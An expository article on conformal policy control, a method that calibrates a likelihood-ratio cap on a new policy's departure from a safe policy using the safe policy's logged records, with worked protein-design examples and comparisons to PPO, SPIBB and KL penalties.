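# Conformal policy control: using a safe policy's records to limit how far a new policy may depart from it

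## Safe policies, logged data and conformal calibration

Conformal policy control is a statistical method for deciding how far an automated system may depart from behaviour that its operators already accept as safe. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues introduced it in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. The method combines two older techniques. Conformal calibration uses errors in past cases to give a guarantee about the next case, and importance weighting reuses data gathered under one rule of behaviour to assess another.

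Protein engineering is one intended use of conformal policy control. A generative model starts from a known protein and proposes altered amino-acid sequences. A laboratory then tries to produce each one and measures how well it works. Cells cannot express some of the sequences, and each of these wastes an experiment. Suppose the laboratory has an older model that stays close to known proteins, wastes few experiments and rarely finds anything much better. It also has a newer model, trained to improve the measured property, whose proposals differ more from known proteins. Nobody has tested the newer model's proposals in the laboratory, so nobody knows how many will fail.

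### The problem and its terms

The context X is the system's input, such as the starting protein or, for a language model that answers medical questions, the user's question. The action A is the system's output. A policy π(a | x) gives the probability of each action a in each context x. The reward r(x, a) measures how well the action serves the goal, and the loss ℓ(x, a) measures how badly it violates a constraint, on a scale from 0 to some maximum B. In the protein case, the loss is 1 for a sequence that cells cannot express and 0 for any other, so B is 1.

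The risk of a policy is its average loss, taken over the contexts that turn up and over the policy's own random choice of actions. The user declares a risk tolerance α, the highest risk they will accept. The problem is then to

maximise E[r(X, A)] over policies π, subject to E[ℓ(X, A)] ≤ α,

where E denotes the average just described. With α = 0.1, a protein model qualifies if at most one proposal in ten fails on average. The constraint covers the average only. A policy could meet it and still fail on every proposal for some rare starting protein.

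The safe policy, π₀, is a reference policy whose risk is assumed to be at most α. Prinster and colleagues consider this assumption mild because π₀ can be a previous deployment, a default in the field or even a uniformly random baseline, provided its risk is within that limit. A user who knows little can set a higher α, but the guarantee is then weaker. The optimised policy, πₜ, is the new policy, which has been trained for reward but not tested.

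Running the safe policy produces logged data, a list of contexts, actions, rewards and losses. Estimating a new policy's performance from another policy's logs is called off-policy evaluation. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives the example of a doctor who wants to assess a new treatment from the records of patients who received the standard one, because a randomised trial would be slow, expensive or unethical.

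In the simplest version of that problem, called a contextual bandit, each context calls for one action, which has no effect on the next context. Reinforcement learning usually deals with sequences, in which a treatment given today changes the patient's condition tomorrow. Offline reinforcement learning, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses previously collected data and collects no more. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the dataset as a set of trajectories (whole runs of states, actions and rewards). They say the main difficulty is that an action missing from the data may lead to states where the learner's estimates are unreliable, and the errors compound from step to step. The rest of this section keeps to single decisions, where the statistics are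 simplest.

### Exchangeability and split conformal prediction

Any inference from past cases to the next one needs some assumption that connects them. Conformal methods use a weak one, exchangeability. A sequence of random cases is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) formally defines Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if, for every permutation σ, the shuffled list Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n) has the same joint distribution as the original.

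Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a small example that fits neither description, in which two binary values come out as (0, 1) or (1, 0) with probability 3/8 each, and as (0, 0) or (1, 1) with probability 1/8 each. Knowing the first value changes the probabilities for the second, but swapping the two leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A series with an upward trend is not exchangeable, because high values tend to come late and shuffling would destroy that pattern.

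If n recorded numbers and one new number are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. Split conformal prediction relies only on this fact. It splits the data into two parts, one for training a predictive model and the other, the calibration data, only for measuring the model's errors.

Take a model that predicts the temperature at which a protein unfolds, and ten calibration proteins on which its errors, in degrees and in increasing order, were

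0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.2, 2.8, 3.1, 4.0.

The user wants an interval around the next prediction that contains the true temperature with probability at least 80 per cent, so α = 0.2. The conformal rule takes the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With ten errors, the rank is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, and the ninth error is 3.1. The next error is equally likely to fall in any of eleven places among the ten, so the interval "prediction ± 3.1" contains the truth in 9 cases out of 11, or 82 per cent. The eighth error, 2.8, would be too small. Eight of the ten recorded errors are no larger than 2.8, but the next error would be no larger in only 8 cases out of 11, or 73 per cent. For 95 per cent, the rank would be 10.45, rounded up to 11, and there is no eleventh error. The rule then returns an interval of infinite width, because ten records are too few to guarantee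 95 per cent with a finite one.

The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of data. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration data, so its intervals are wide. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) also show that, if there are no ties, the chance that the interval contains the truth exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). With the 500 or so calibration points they suggest, the excess is at most about 0.2 percentage points. They stress that this probability is marginal, meaning that it is averaged over random draws of both the calibration data and the new case. An unlucky calibration set can therefore give intervals that are too narrow, and the true values for a difficult kind of protein can fall outside their intervals more often than average.

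### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from intervals, which either contain the truth or miss it, to errors that come in degrees. In one application, a model assigns each pixel in an image of the gut a probability of belonging to a polyp, and the procedure marks every pixel whose probability is at least 1 − λ. The loss is the fraction of true polyp pixels left unmarked. Raising λ marks more pixels, so the loss can only fall or stay level. At the highest λ, the procedure marks the whole image, which misses no polyp pixels but is useless. The aim is therefore to find the smallest λ that keeps the loss acceptably low.

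Write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss on calibration case i at setting λ. The rule chooses the smallest λ for which

[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B stands for the loss on the next case, which is not yet known and is therefore set to its maximum. If no λ passes, the procedure uses the largest available value, which is assumed to be safe.

Assuming the maximum loss B for the unseen case has a large effect when there are few records. With B = 1, α = 0.1 and 19 calibration images, the 19 losses may add up to at most 1, an average of 0.053, so almost half the tolerance is reserved for the unseen case. With 999 images, the recorded average may reach 0.099. With eight images or fewer, the tolerance cannot be met even if every recorded loss is zero.

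Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. For the ten unfolding temperatures, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/11 ≤ 0.2, which allows one miss. The narrowest interval that leaves out only one of the ten errors has half-width 3.1, as before.

The proof compares the setting the rule picks, λ̂, with one that could be found only by also knowing the next case's loss. This second setting, λ*, is the smallest at which the true average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The rule assumes a loss for the next case that is at least as large as its real loss, so λ̂ is never smaller than λ*. Losses fall as λ grows, so the next case's loss at λ̂ is no greater than its loss at λ*. By exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ* is their average loss, which is at most α. Therefore E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)]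 ≤ α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the rule is only slightly stricter than necessary. For independent, non-negative losses without abrupt jumps, the risk is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). Their experiments closely match this. Using 1,000 calibration images of polyps and a tolerance of 0.1, they repeated the split into calibration and validation data 1,000 times and found a mean risk of 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. On a collection of everyday photographs, where the task was to list the objects shown, they used 4,000 calibration images and found a mean of 0.0996, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. With a mean so near the limit and a spread of that size, a sizeable share of the individual splits must have had a risk above 0.1. The guarantee permits this because it bounds the expected loss, not the loss for any one calibration set.

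The step from λ̂ back to λ* works only if the loss falls steadily as λ grows. If the loss can rise again, a larger λ may not be safer. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some such losses the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to its maximum, B, whatever tolerance the user chose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) splits the proof of risk control into two parts, showing first that steadily falling losses make the chosen setting stable and then that stability controls the risk. The second part could therefore also support guarantees where stability is established in some other way.

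In protein design, no setting of λ can change whether cells can express a given sequence. Prinster and colleagues therefore apply the adjustable parameter to the policy, where it limits how much more probable an action may become than it was under the safe policy. The parameter changes how often the system takes each action, but not the action's loss. But then the records come from one policy and the next action from another, so old and new cases are no longer exchangeable. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022) faced the same mismatch in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* when they built prediction intervals for a new policy's outcomes. They handled it with weighted exchangeability, a relaxed condition that holds once each record has a suitable weight.

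### Importance weighting

The weights come from an identity that statisticians have used since the 1950s. If π₀ produced the records and πₜ is the new policy, then

E[ℓ(X, A)] under πₜ = E[(πₜ(A | X) / π₀(A | X)) × ℓ(X, A)] under π₀.

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the action is under the new policy as under the safe one in the same context. The identity holds because averaging under π₀ multiplies each action's term by π₀(a | x), which cancels the ratio's denominator and leaves the average under πₜ.

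Suppose a protein model has two possible actions, a cautious edit and a bold one. The safe policy chooses the cautious edit 90 per cent of the time, and its log of 1,000 proposals looks like this:

| | Cautious edit | Bold edit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the safe policy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Recorded proposals | 900 | 100 |
| Recorded failures | 45 | 40 |
| Probability under the new policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
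| Likelihood ratio | 0.56 | 5 |

The safe policy failed 85 times in 1,000, a risk of 0.085, which is within a tolerance of 0.1. To estimate the new policy's risk, the laboratory counts each cautious failure as 0.56 of a failure and each bold failure as 5. The cautious failures then add up to 25 and the bold ones to 200, so the estimated risk is 225 in 1,000, or 0.225. A direct calculation gives the same result: half the proposals would fail at the cautious rate of 5 per cent and half at the bold rate of 40 per cent, which makes 22.5 per cent overall. The laboratory has learned that the new policy is well over the tolerance without making any of the proteins it proposes. By the same arithmetic, a policy that chose the bold edit one time in seven would have a risk of exactly 0.1.

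The example also shows how such estimates can be fragile. Bold edits make up a tenth of the records but supply 200 of the 225 weighted failures. Five more bold failures, an ordinary fluctuation in a hundred trials, would raise the estimate by 0.025, while five more cautious ones would raise it by 0.003. Taufiq identifies this as a central weakness of off-policy evaluation, because the ratios take extreme values and the estimate becomes very noisy when two policies differ greatly. Conformal policy control caps the ratios, which limits how heavily any single record can count.

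The identity depends on several conditions. The safe policy must give some probability to every action the new policy might take (*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, 2026), because reweighting the log cannot account for actions that never appear in it. The environment must stay the same. The log must also record every factor that influenced the choice of action and is relevant to the outcome, a condition Taufiq calls no unmeasured confounding. This condition holds when software chooses actions from the logged context alone, but fails when a doctor adjusts treatment because a patient looks frail and does not record it.

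Finally, the probability of each logged action must be known. For human decisions it usually has to be estimated, which adds error. For software the operator can record it, as Netflix does when it chooses artwork for its titles. According to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026), the company serves a small share of its traffic with a randomised policy and logs the exact probability of each image when it appears. Its engineers then reweight those records to estimate how a new model would have performed, without an A/B test. Prinster and colleagues also rely on known probabilities. An agent can compute exactly how likely each candidate policy is to take an untried action, even though the outcome of that action is unknown.

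### The optimiser's curse

An engineer could use this tool to order candidate policies from most to least cautious, estimate the risk of each from the safe policy's records, and deploy the least cautious one whose estimate is at most α. Even if every estimate is unbiased, this procedure tends to deploy policies whose true risk is higher than estimated.

If ten candidates each have a true risk of 0.12 and the tolerance is 0.10, none of them should pass. Suppose their risk estimates are correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.02. Each candidate then has about a 16 per cent chance of having an estimated risk below 0.10, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 82 per cent. When that happens, the engineer deploys a candidate whose risk was underestimated by at least 0.02, because only such a candidate could pass.

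Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which considers business decisions where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their calculations in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. When three options have equal true value and the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, the average excess is 1.54 standard deviations.

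The general proof compares the winner with the truly best option. The winner's estimate is at least as high, since it won, and its true value is no higher. So the winner's overestimate is at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero. For risks, where the lowest estimate wins, selection favours candidates whose risk the data understate.

The example assumes independent estimates, so it overstates the bias expected in practice. Smith and Winkler point out that positive correlation between estimates reduces the expected disappointment, and the candidates' errors will often be correlated because their estimates use the same records. Some bias remains, however. The candidates that depart furthest from the safe policy, which the engineer would most like to deploy, also have the most extreme likelihood ratios and therefore the noisiest estimates.

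Training can also introduce bias, because an optimiser that searches for high reward in limited data tends to favour actions whose apparent advantage is partly luck. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes the bias that results when analysts optimise and evaluate a policy on the same historical dataset. Holding back calibration data addresses that problem but not selection among candidates, because an engineer who compares ten policies on the held-out records is also using those records to choose. A further untouched portion of data would give an unbiased estimate for the chosen policy, but would leave fewer records for everything else. If the estimate were too high, the engineer would have to choose again and would need yet another portion.

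Deploying each candidate would measure its risk directly, without the statistics, but it would expose the laboratory or the patients to the harm the tolerance is meant to limit. Prinster and colleagues aim for a guarantee that also covers the selection. They ask, "How much behavior change is too much?" To answer this, they have only the outcomes in the safe policy's records.

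## Limiting a new policy by how far it departs from the safe one

Prinster and colleagues use the likelihood ratio to measure how far a new policy departs from the safe one, and they cap it at a single number, the likelihood-ratio bound β. Each value of β defines a different policy, so two trained models are enough to provide the full range of candidates, ordered from most to least cautious.

### The constrained policy

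Given a safe policy π₀, an optimised policy πₜ and a bound β greater than 0, the constrained policy is

π_β(a | x) = min(πₜ(a | x), β × π₀(a | x)) / ψ(β),

where ψ(β) is the sum of the numerator over all the actions available in context x. An action whose likelihood ratio is at most β enters the numerator with its probability under the optimised policy. An action with a higher ratio enters with β times its probability under the safe policy. If the cap has removed anything, the numerators add up to less than 1, and dividing by ψ(β) brings the total back to 1. The division multiplies every action by the same factor, so the uncapped actions end up more probable than they were under the optimised policy.

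In the earlier protein example, bold edits make up a tenth of the safe policy's proposals and half of the optimised policy's, so the likelihood ratios are 0.56 for cautious edits and 5 for bold ones. With β = 2, the probability of a cautious edit stays at 0.5 and that of a bold edit drops from 0.5 to 0.2. These add up to 0.7, and dividing each by 0.7 gives 0.71 and 0.29. The risks below assume, as before, that 5 per cent of cautious edits and 40 per cent of bold ones fail.

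| β | Cautious edit after the cap | Bold edit after the cap | Sum, ψ(β) | Final share of bold edits | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.556 | 0.10 | 0.085 |
| 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.14 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.225 |

The top row is the safe policy and the bottom row is the optimised one. In general, when β is no larger than the smallest likelihood ratio, every numerator equals β × π₀, so the division cancels β and the safe policy remains. When β is at least as large as the largest ratio, the cap has no effect and the optimised policy remains.

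β can be below 1 because the cap applies before the rescaling. After rescaling, the policy's highest ratio to the safe policy is β/ψ(β), which is 1 in the top row and 1.67 at β = 1. The safe policy has a ratio of exactly 1 to itself, so β = 1 does not give the safe policy. Here it also exceeds the tolerance of 0.1, which corresponds to β = 0.83, so a search starting at β = 1 would have started too high.

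The same β applies in every context, but its effect depends on how the two policies differ there. Where they assign the same probabilities, the cap scales every action's probability equally, and rescaling undoes it. Where they differ, uncapped actions keep their relative probabilities from the optimised policy, while capped actions take theirs from the safe policy. A protein model constrained this way follows the new model where the new model departs little from the old one, and follows the old model elsewhere.

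The safe end of the range exists only if the optimised policy gives some probability to everything the safe policy does. If training had eliminated the cautious edit, its ratio would be 0 and no positive β could restore it. Prinster and colleagues suggest replacing πₜ with the mixture (1 − δ)πₜ + δπ₀ for some small δ, so that no ratio falls below δ. An action that the safe policy never takes has a cap of zero, so the constrained policy never takes it either.

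### Drawing actions from it

Computing ψ(β) takes one addition when there are two possible edits, but a protein of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, about 10¹³⁰, and no computer can add up that many terms. A generative model can still compute the probability of any single sequence by multiplying the probabilities of its successive parts. Accept-reject sampling, which goes back to John von Neumann, needs only these individual probabilities.

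The computer draws an action from one of the two policies and works out an acceptance probability for it. With that probability it passes the action on, and otherwise it discards the action and draws again. The acceptance probability is

min(1, β × π₀(a | x) / πₜ(a | x)) for a draw from the optimised policy, and

min(1, πₜ(a | x) / (β × π₀(a | x))) for a draw from the safe policy.

The probability of drawing an action from the optimised policy and accepting it is πₜ × min(1, βπ₀/πₜ) = min(πₜ, βπ₀), which is the numerator of the constrained policy. Redrawing after each rejection rescales this numerator, so there is no need to know ψ(β). For draws from the safe policy, this probability is the same numerator divided by β, which doesn't change the relative frequencies of accepted actions.

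The overall acceptance rate is ψ(β) for draws from the optimised policy and ψ(β)/β for draws from the safe one. Sampling from the safe policy therefore takes fewer draws per accepted sample when β is below 1, and sampling from the optimised policy takes fewer when β is above 1. In the protein example at β = 0.83, the computer accepts 70 per cent of draws from the safe policy and 58 per cent from the optimised one. At β = 2, it accepts 35 per cent from the safe policy and 70 per cent from the optimised one.

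Real acceptance rates can be far lower, because small differences in token probability multiply along a sequence. If the new model makes each of 32 successive tokens 1.2 times as probable as the old model did, the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence is about 340. At β = 1, that sequence would be accepted about once in every 340 times it was drawn from the optimised policy. At intermediate values of β, drawing from either policy alone can be inefficient, in which case Prinster and colleagues propose drawing from a mixture of the two. This requires a constant at least as large as the highest ratio of the numerator to the mixture's probability. They estimate that maximum from a sample of draws, and if the sample misses it, the accepted actions no longer follow the constrained policy exactly.

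When rejections are too frequent, or no usable worst-case constant is available, the method uses a version of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. The algorithm starts with a current action and draws a candidate to replace it. For each action, it computes r, the numerator min(πₜ, βπ₀) divided by the probability with which the source produces that action. It then moves to the candidate with probability min(1, r(candidate)/r(current)) and otherwise repeats the current action. The algorithm needs no worst-case constant because it compares each candidate only with the current action. But its output matches the constrained policy only in the long run, whereas accept-reject sampling is exact from the first accepted draw. A guarantee about the constrained policy therefore applies to the algorithm's output only to the extent that the chain has converged.

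A rejected action is never carried out. Acceptance depends on an action's probabilities under the two policies, not on its loss, so the computer can discard a protein sequence without anyone making the protein. For the same reason, rejection does not show that a particular action would have failed. The bold edits that are accepted still fail 40 per cent of the time, and the constrained policy has a lower risk only because it makes fewer of them.

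The procedure also leaves both models unchanged, using the optimised policy's probabilities without altering its weights or training process. In the example, a laboratory that relaxed its tolerance from 0.10 to 0.15 would raise β from 0.83 to 2 without retraining either model. The procedure does require more computation at the time of use, because the laboratory has to run both models and may need many draws for each action it carries out. It also needs the probabilities from both models, so it cannot be used with a commercial model that returns only text.

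### Other limits on policy change

Keeping a new policy close to a trusted one is a much older idea. Prinster and colleagues trace it to a 2002 result by Kakade and Langford, which bounds a new policy's risk by the reference policy's risk plus a penalty that grows with the distance between them. For single decisions, one such distance is total variation, the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others. Moving an amount m can add at most B × m to the risk. In the protein example, a safe risk of 0.085 and a tolerance of 0.1 leave room to move 0.015 of the probability, which would allow bold edits 11.5 per cent of the time, while the true limit is 14.3 per cent. The bound is too strict because it assumes that all the moved probability replaces guaranteed success with guaranteed failure. Going further requires either data on outcomes or a setting chosen by hand, and most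 existing methods use a hand-chosen setting.

Many training methods subtract a KL penalty, λ × KL(π ‖ π₀), from the reward, where the developer picks the weight λ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Because the penalty applies to an average, it hardly restrains a single rare action. Raising an action's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a likelihood ratio of 100 but adds only about 0.005 to the divergence. A cap on the ratio is stricter. No action in the constrained policy has a ratio above β/ψ(β), so the policy's KL divergence from the safe policy is at most the logarithm of β/ψ(β).

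Trust-region policy optimisation sets a hard limit on the divergence at each training update, which *BandPO* (2026) describes as keeping the new policy in a small neighbourhood of the old one. The old policy is the version before the latest update, so a long series of permitted updates can still end far from the starting point. Enforcing the limit also takes too much computation for large models, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) replaces it with clipping. For each sampled action, training stops rewarding further change once the likelihood ratio has left the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction that training favours. The developer chooses ε, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) suggests 0.2.

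PPO's clipping removes the incentive to push an action's probability ratio further outside the clipping range, but the ratio can still move further out because updates for other actions change the same network weights. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that PPO cannot keep the ratio within its range. Conformal policy control applies its cap to the probabilities at deployment, so the cap holds for every action.

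One criticism of PPO might seem to apply to any cap on ratios. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare two changes in the probability a language model gives to a next token. When a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although the probability has changed by less than 0.01. When a dominant token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is about 0.81 and can pass unclipped, although the probability has changed by 0.19. They conclude that clipping slows useful learning about rare tokens and allows large shifts that can destabilise training.

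Like PPO, the constrained policy severely restricts rare actions. With β = 2, the numerator for the rare token would be at most 0.0002. This restriction has a justification that PPO's lacks, since the ratios also serve as weights in the risk estimate. The constrained policy also prevents the large shift away from the dominant token. The 0.19 taken from that token would have to go to the others, which together had 0.01 under the old policy. With β = 2, their numerators can total at most 0.02, and rescaling returns the dominant token to about 0.98.

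**Conservative Q-learning**, a method for offline reinforcement learning, limits the policy indirectly by lowering some estimates of reward. A Q-value is the estimated total future reward from taking an action in a given state. These estimates are unreliable for actions missing from the data, so the method adds a training penalty that lowers them. The learned policy therefore tends to prefer actions that the data support. The developer chooses the penalty's weight, and the method sets no explicit bound on how far the policy moves.

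*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) bases the limit on how many records the log has of each action in each state. If an action has fewer than N∧ records in a given state, the new policy keeps the safe policy's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated return among those with enough records. With a chosen confidence, the new policy's return is then at most ζ below the safe policy's. The guarantee covers return, not failure rate, so a new policy could satisfy it while failing more often than the safe policy if its successes were worth more.

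The user must choose the threshold N∧, and theory gives little practical help. Laroche and colleagues ran an experiment on a grid of 25 squares with four moves, where the safe policy's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. To guarantee a return within 0.1 of the safe policy's at 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires about eight million records of every move in every square. In their simulations, a threshold of 20 was already safe, and with large datasets the results were close to the best possible. They found this by repeating the experiment 100,000 times, which nobody can do in a real laboratory or with real patients.

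SPIBB also has variants that come closer to a cap on ratios. One allows a rarely recorded action to become less probable than under the safe policy, but not more. This bounds the likelihood ratio at 1 for those actions and leaves it unbounded for the rest. The variant lost the theoretical guarantee but was safer than the original in most of the tests. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) allows small changes to uncertain actions instead of none. Adapting the limit to the evidence for each action is an advantage over a single β, but it depends on actions recurring in the log. In protein design, hardly any sequence appears twice, so a plain count would make the new policy copy the safe one almost everywhere.

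**The ratio filter.** The closest forerunner of conformal policy control comes from protein engineering. In *Beyond the training set*, Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023) train a classifier to tell newly designed sequences from training sequences. If the classifier gives a sequence probability ρ of being a new design, then ρ/(1 − ρ) approximates the ratio of the two densities, and the practitioner discards designs whose ratio exceeds a cutoff. The filter removes these designs entirely, whereas the constrained policy keeps them at a lower frequency. With a threshold of 2 in the two-edit example, a filter would allow no bold edits, while the cap allows 29 per cent. The filter's ratio is also an estimate, whereas Prinster and colleagues compute theirs from the two models.

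Damani and colleagues tested the filter on the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. They ran an optimiser for 15 rounds from each of nine starting sequences and measured about 5,000 designs in the laboratory. Their model had predicted that every design would assemble into a working virus, but the fraction that did fell over the rounds, while the classifier's score rose. They then considered what would have happened under different cutoffs if they had chosen only the 100 designs with the best predictions. With some cutoffs, those 100 included the best design of all. With looser ones, more of the 100 failed and the best of them was worse. The ratio therefore helps predict failure, but they could tell which cutoffs worked only because they had already measured all the designs.

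### What a setting leaves unsaid

Prinster and colleagues object to all of these methods for the same reason. Users know what failure rate they can accept, but they have to choose a penalty weight, a radius or a cutoff without knowing what failure rate it will produce. A λ of 0.1 may lead to 2 per cent failures in one application and 60 per cent in another. To find out the rate, the user has to deploy the policy at several settings and count the failures.

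A simulated search for the highest point of a two-dimensional function, parts of which are off limits, illustrates the problem. The baseline was a standard optimiser that learns both the function and the forbidden region as it goes. It had one adjustable setting, a temperature that controls how randomly it picks the next point. At all three temperatures tested, the baseline broke the constraint more often than the tolerance of 0.4 allowed. With conformal policy control added to the same optimiser, violations stayed well below 0.4 and the reward was about as good or slightly better. This is modest evidence, because the test covered only three temperatures. Temperature also does not control the distance from a safe policy, so the test provides little evidence about how a well-tuned KL penalty would have done.

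The same objection could be made to β, which is not a failure rate either. Nobody could guess that 0.83 is the right value in the protein example without knowing how often each edit fails. The difference is that conformal policy control calculates β from the declared tolerance and the safe policy's records. Prinster and colleagues also prove that a more general version of this calculation works for any setting that changes the policy smoothly enough, so a developer could in principle calibrate some of the older limits too. A KL penalty would be awkward to calibrate, since each new weight normally means training another model. The older methods remain useful for producing the optimised policy, because the cap works on any πₜ whose probabilities the user can compute.

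## Setting the limit from the safe policy's records

In one round of Prinster and colleagues' method, the operator runs the safe policy, records what happens, and splits the records at random into training data and calibration data. The optimised policy learns from the training data. Then, before deployment, the operator uses the calibration data only to choose β̂, the value of β at which the constrained policy will run.

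### The calibration algorithm

The algorithm needs the two policies, the calibration data, the tolerance α, the maximum loss B and a fresh batch of proposals drawn from the optimised policy. Nobody carries out these proposals, so they have no recorded losses and take only computing time to produce.

The computer first calculates the likelihood ratio ρ = πₜ(a | x) / π₀(a | x) for every calibration record and every proposal, using logarithms because the probability of a long sequence is often too small to store accurately. The sorted ratios become the grid, the list of β values to try. In protein design nearly every sequence has its own ratio, so 1,000 records and 1,000 proposals give a grid of almost 2,000 values.

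The algorithm first sets β̂ to β_min, a value low enough to give the safe policy. It then goes through the grid in increasing order and repeats the same calculation at each β.

The method first estimates the normaliser, ψ(β). Averaging min(1, β/ρ) over the proposals gives an unbiased estimate, as does averaging min(ρ, β) over draws from the safe policy.

Each record then receives a weight,

wᵢ = π_β(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / π₀(Aᵢ | Xᵢ),

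which is the importance weight from earlier with the constrained policy in the numerator.

The next action also needs a weight, but the computer will draw that action only after calibration, so nobody knows what it will be. The algorithm therefore takes the largest weight it can find among sampled actions, w_max, and assumes that the next action will incur the maximum loss. The corrected risk estimate is

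R(β) = [w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ + w_max × B] / [w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max],

where ℓᵢ is the loss in record i. The test-point weight is w_max divided by the denominator, so it is the share of the estimate that the unseen action takes up. When all the weights are equal, the formula becomes the rule of conformal risk control.

If R(β) is at most α, the algorithm stores this β as β̂ and moves to the next value. It stops at the first β where R(β) exceeds α and returns the last stored β̂. If R(β) does not exceed α anywhere on the grid, it returns infinity, which removes the cap, so the optimised policy is deployed unchanged.

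If the first value exceeds α, the algorithm returns β_min and the safe policy stays in use. This fallback relies on the safe policy's risk being within the tolerance, which the algorithm does not check. With a tolerance of 0.1, it would return the safe policy even if half of the calibration records were failures. An operator would need to check the safe policy's recorded failure rate separately.

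### Three actions and a thousand records

Suppose a system chooses among three actions in a single context, and its operator has 1,000 calibration records. A violation has a loss of 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the safe policy | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Probability under the optimised policy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.11 | 3.33 | 60 |
| Records | 900 | 90 | 10 |
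| Recorded violations | 9 | 9 | 2 |

The safe policy's recorded risk is 20 in 1,000, or 0.02. Reweighting the records gives the optimised policy a risk of 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.151. Most of that comes from C, for which the operator has ten records.

With β = 0.5, the cap leaves A at 0.10 and lowers B to 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 and C to 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Dividing each by their sum, ψ(0.5) = 0.15, gives a policy that chooses A 66.7 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 3.3 per cent. Each A record then has a weight of 0.667/0.90 = 0.74, and each B or C record a weight of 3.33. The nine A violations count as 6.7, the nine B violations as 30 and the two C violations as 6.7, for a total of 43.3. The unseen action could be a B or a C, so w_max is 3.33, and adding it brings the numerator to 46.7. The weights of the 1,000 records add up to exactly 1,000 because the log matches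 the safe policy's probabilities, which a real log would do only roughly. The corrected risk is therefore 46.7/1,003.3 = 0.047.

With a tolerance of 0.05, β = 0.5 passes, so the search continues. At β = 0.6, the same arithmetic gives 0.051, which is too high. On a fine grid, the search stops at about 0.575. With a tolerance of 0.10, it continues to about 4.7.

| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Weighted risk, records only | w_max | Corrected risk |
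|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.021 |
| 0.575 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.047 | 3.7 | 0.050 |
| 3.33 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.087 | 7.7 | 0.094 |
| 4.7 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.090 | 10.5 | 0.100 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.151 | 60 | 0.199 |

Doubling the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.10 raises β about eightfold. The resulting policy chooses C about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent under the safe policy and 60 per cent under the optimised policy. Because of the rescaling, it chooses B 67 per cent of the time, up from 9 per cent under the safe policy and more than twice as often as the optimised policy does.

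The allowance for the unseen action adds only about 0.01 to the estimate at β = 4.7, but without it the search with α = 0.10 would have continued to β = 9, and C would have made up 18 per cent of actions. The estimate from the records alone rises slowly in this range, so a small addition moves the stopping point a long way. The optimised policy has an estimated risk of 0.151 but passes only when the tolerance reaches about 0.2, because a single unseen C would have a weight of 60 against 1,000 for all the records together. More records would lower the unseen action's share of the total weight.

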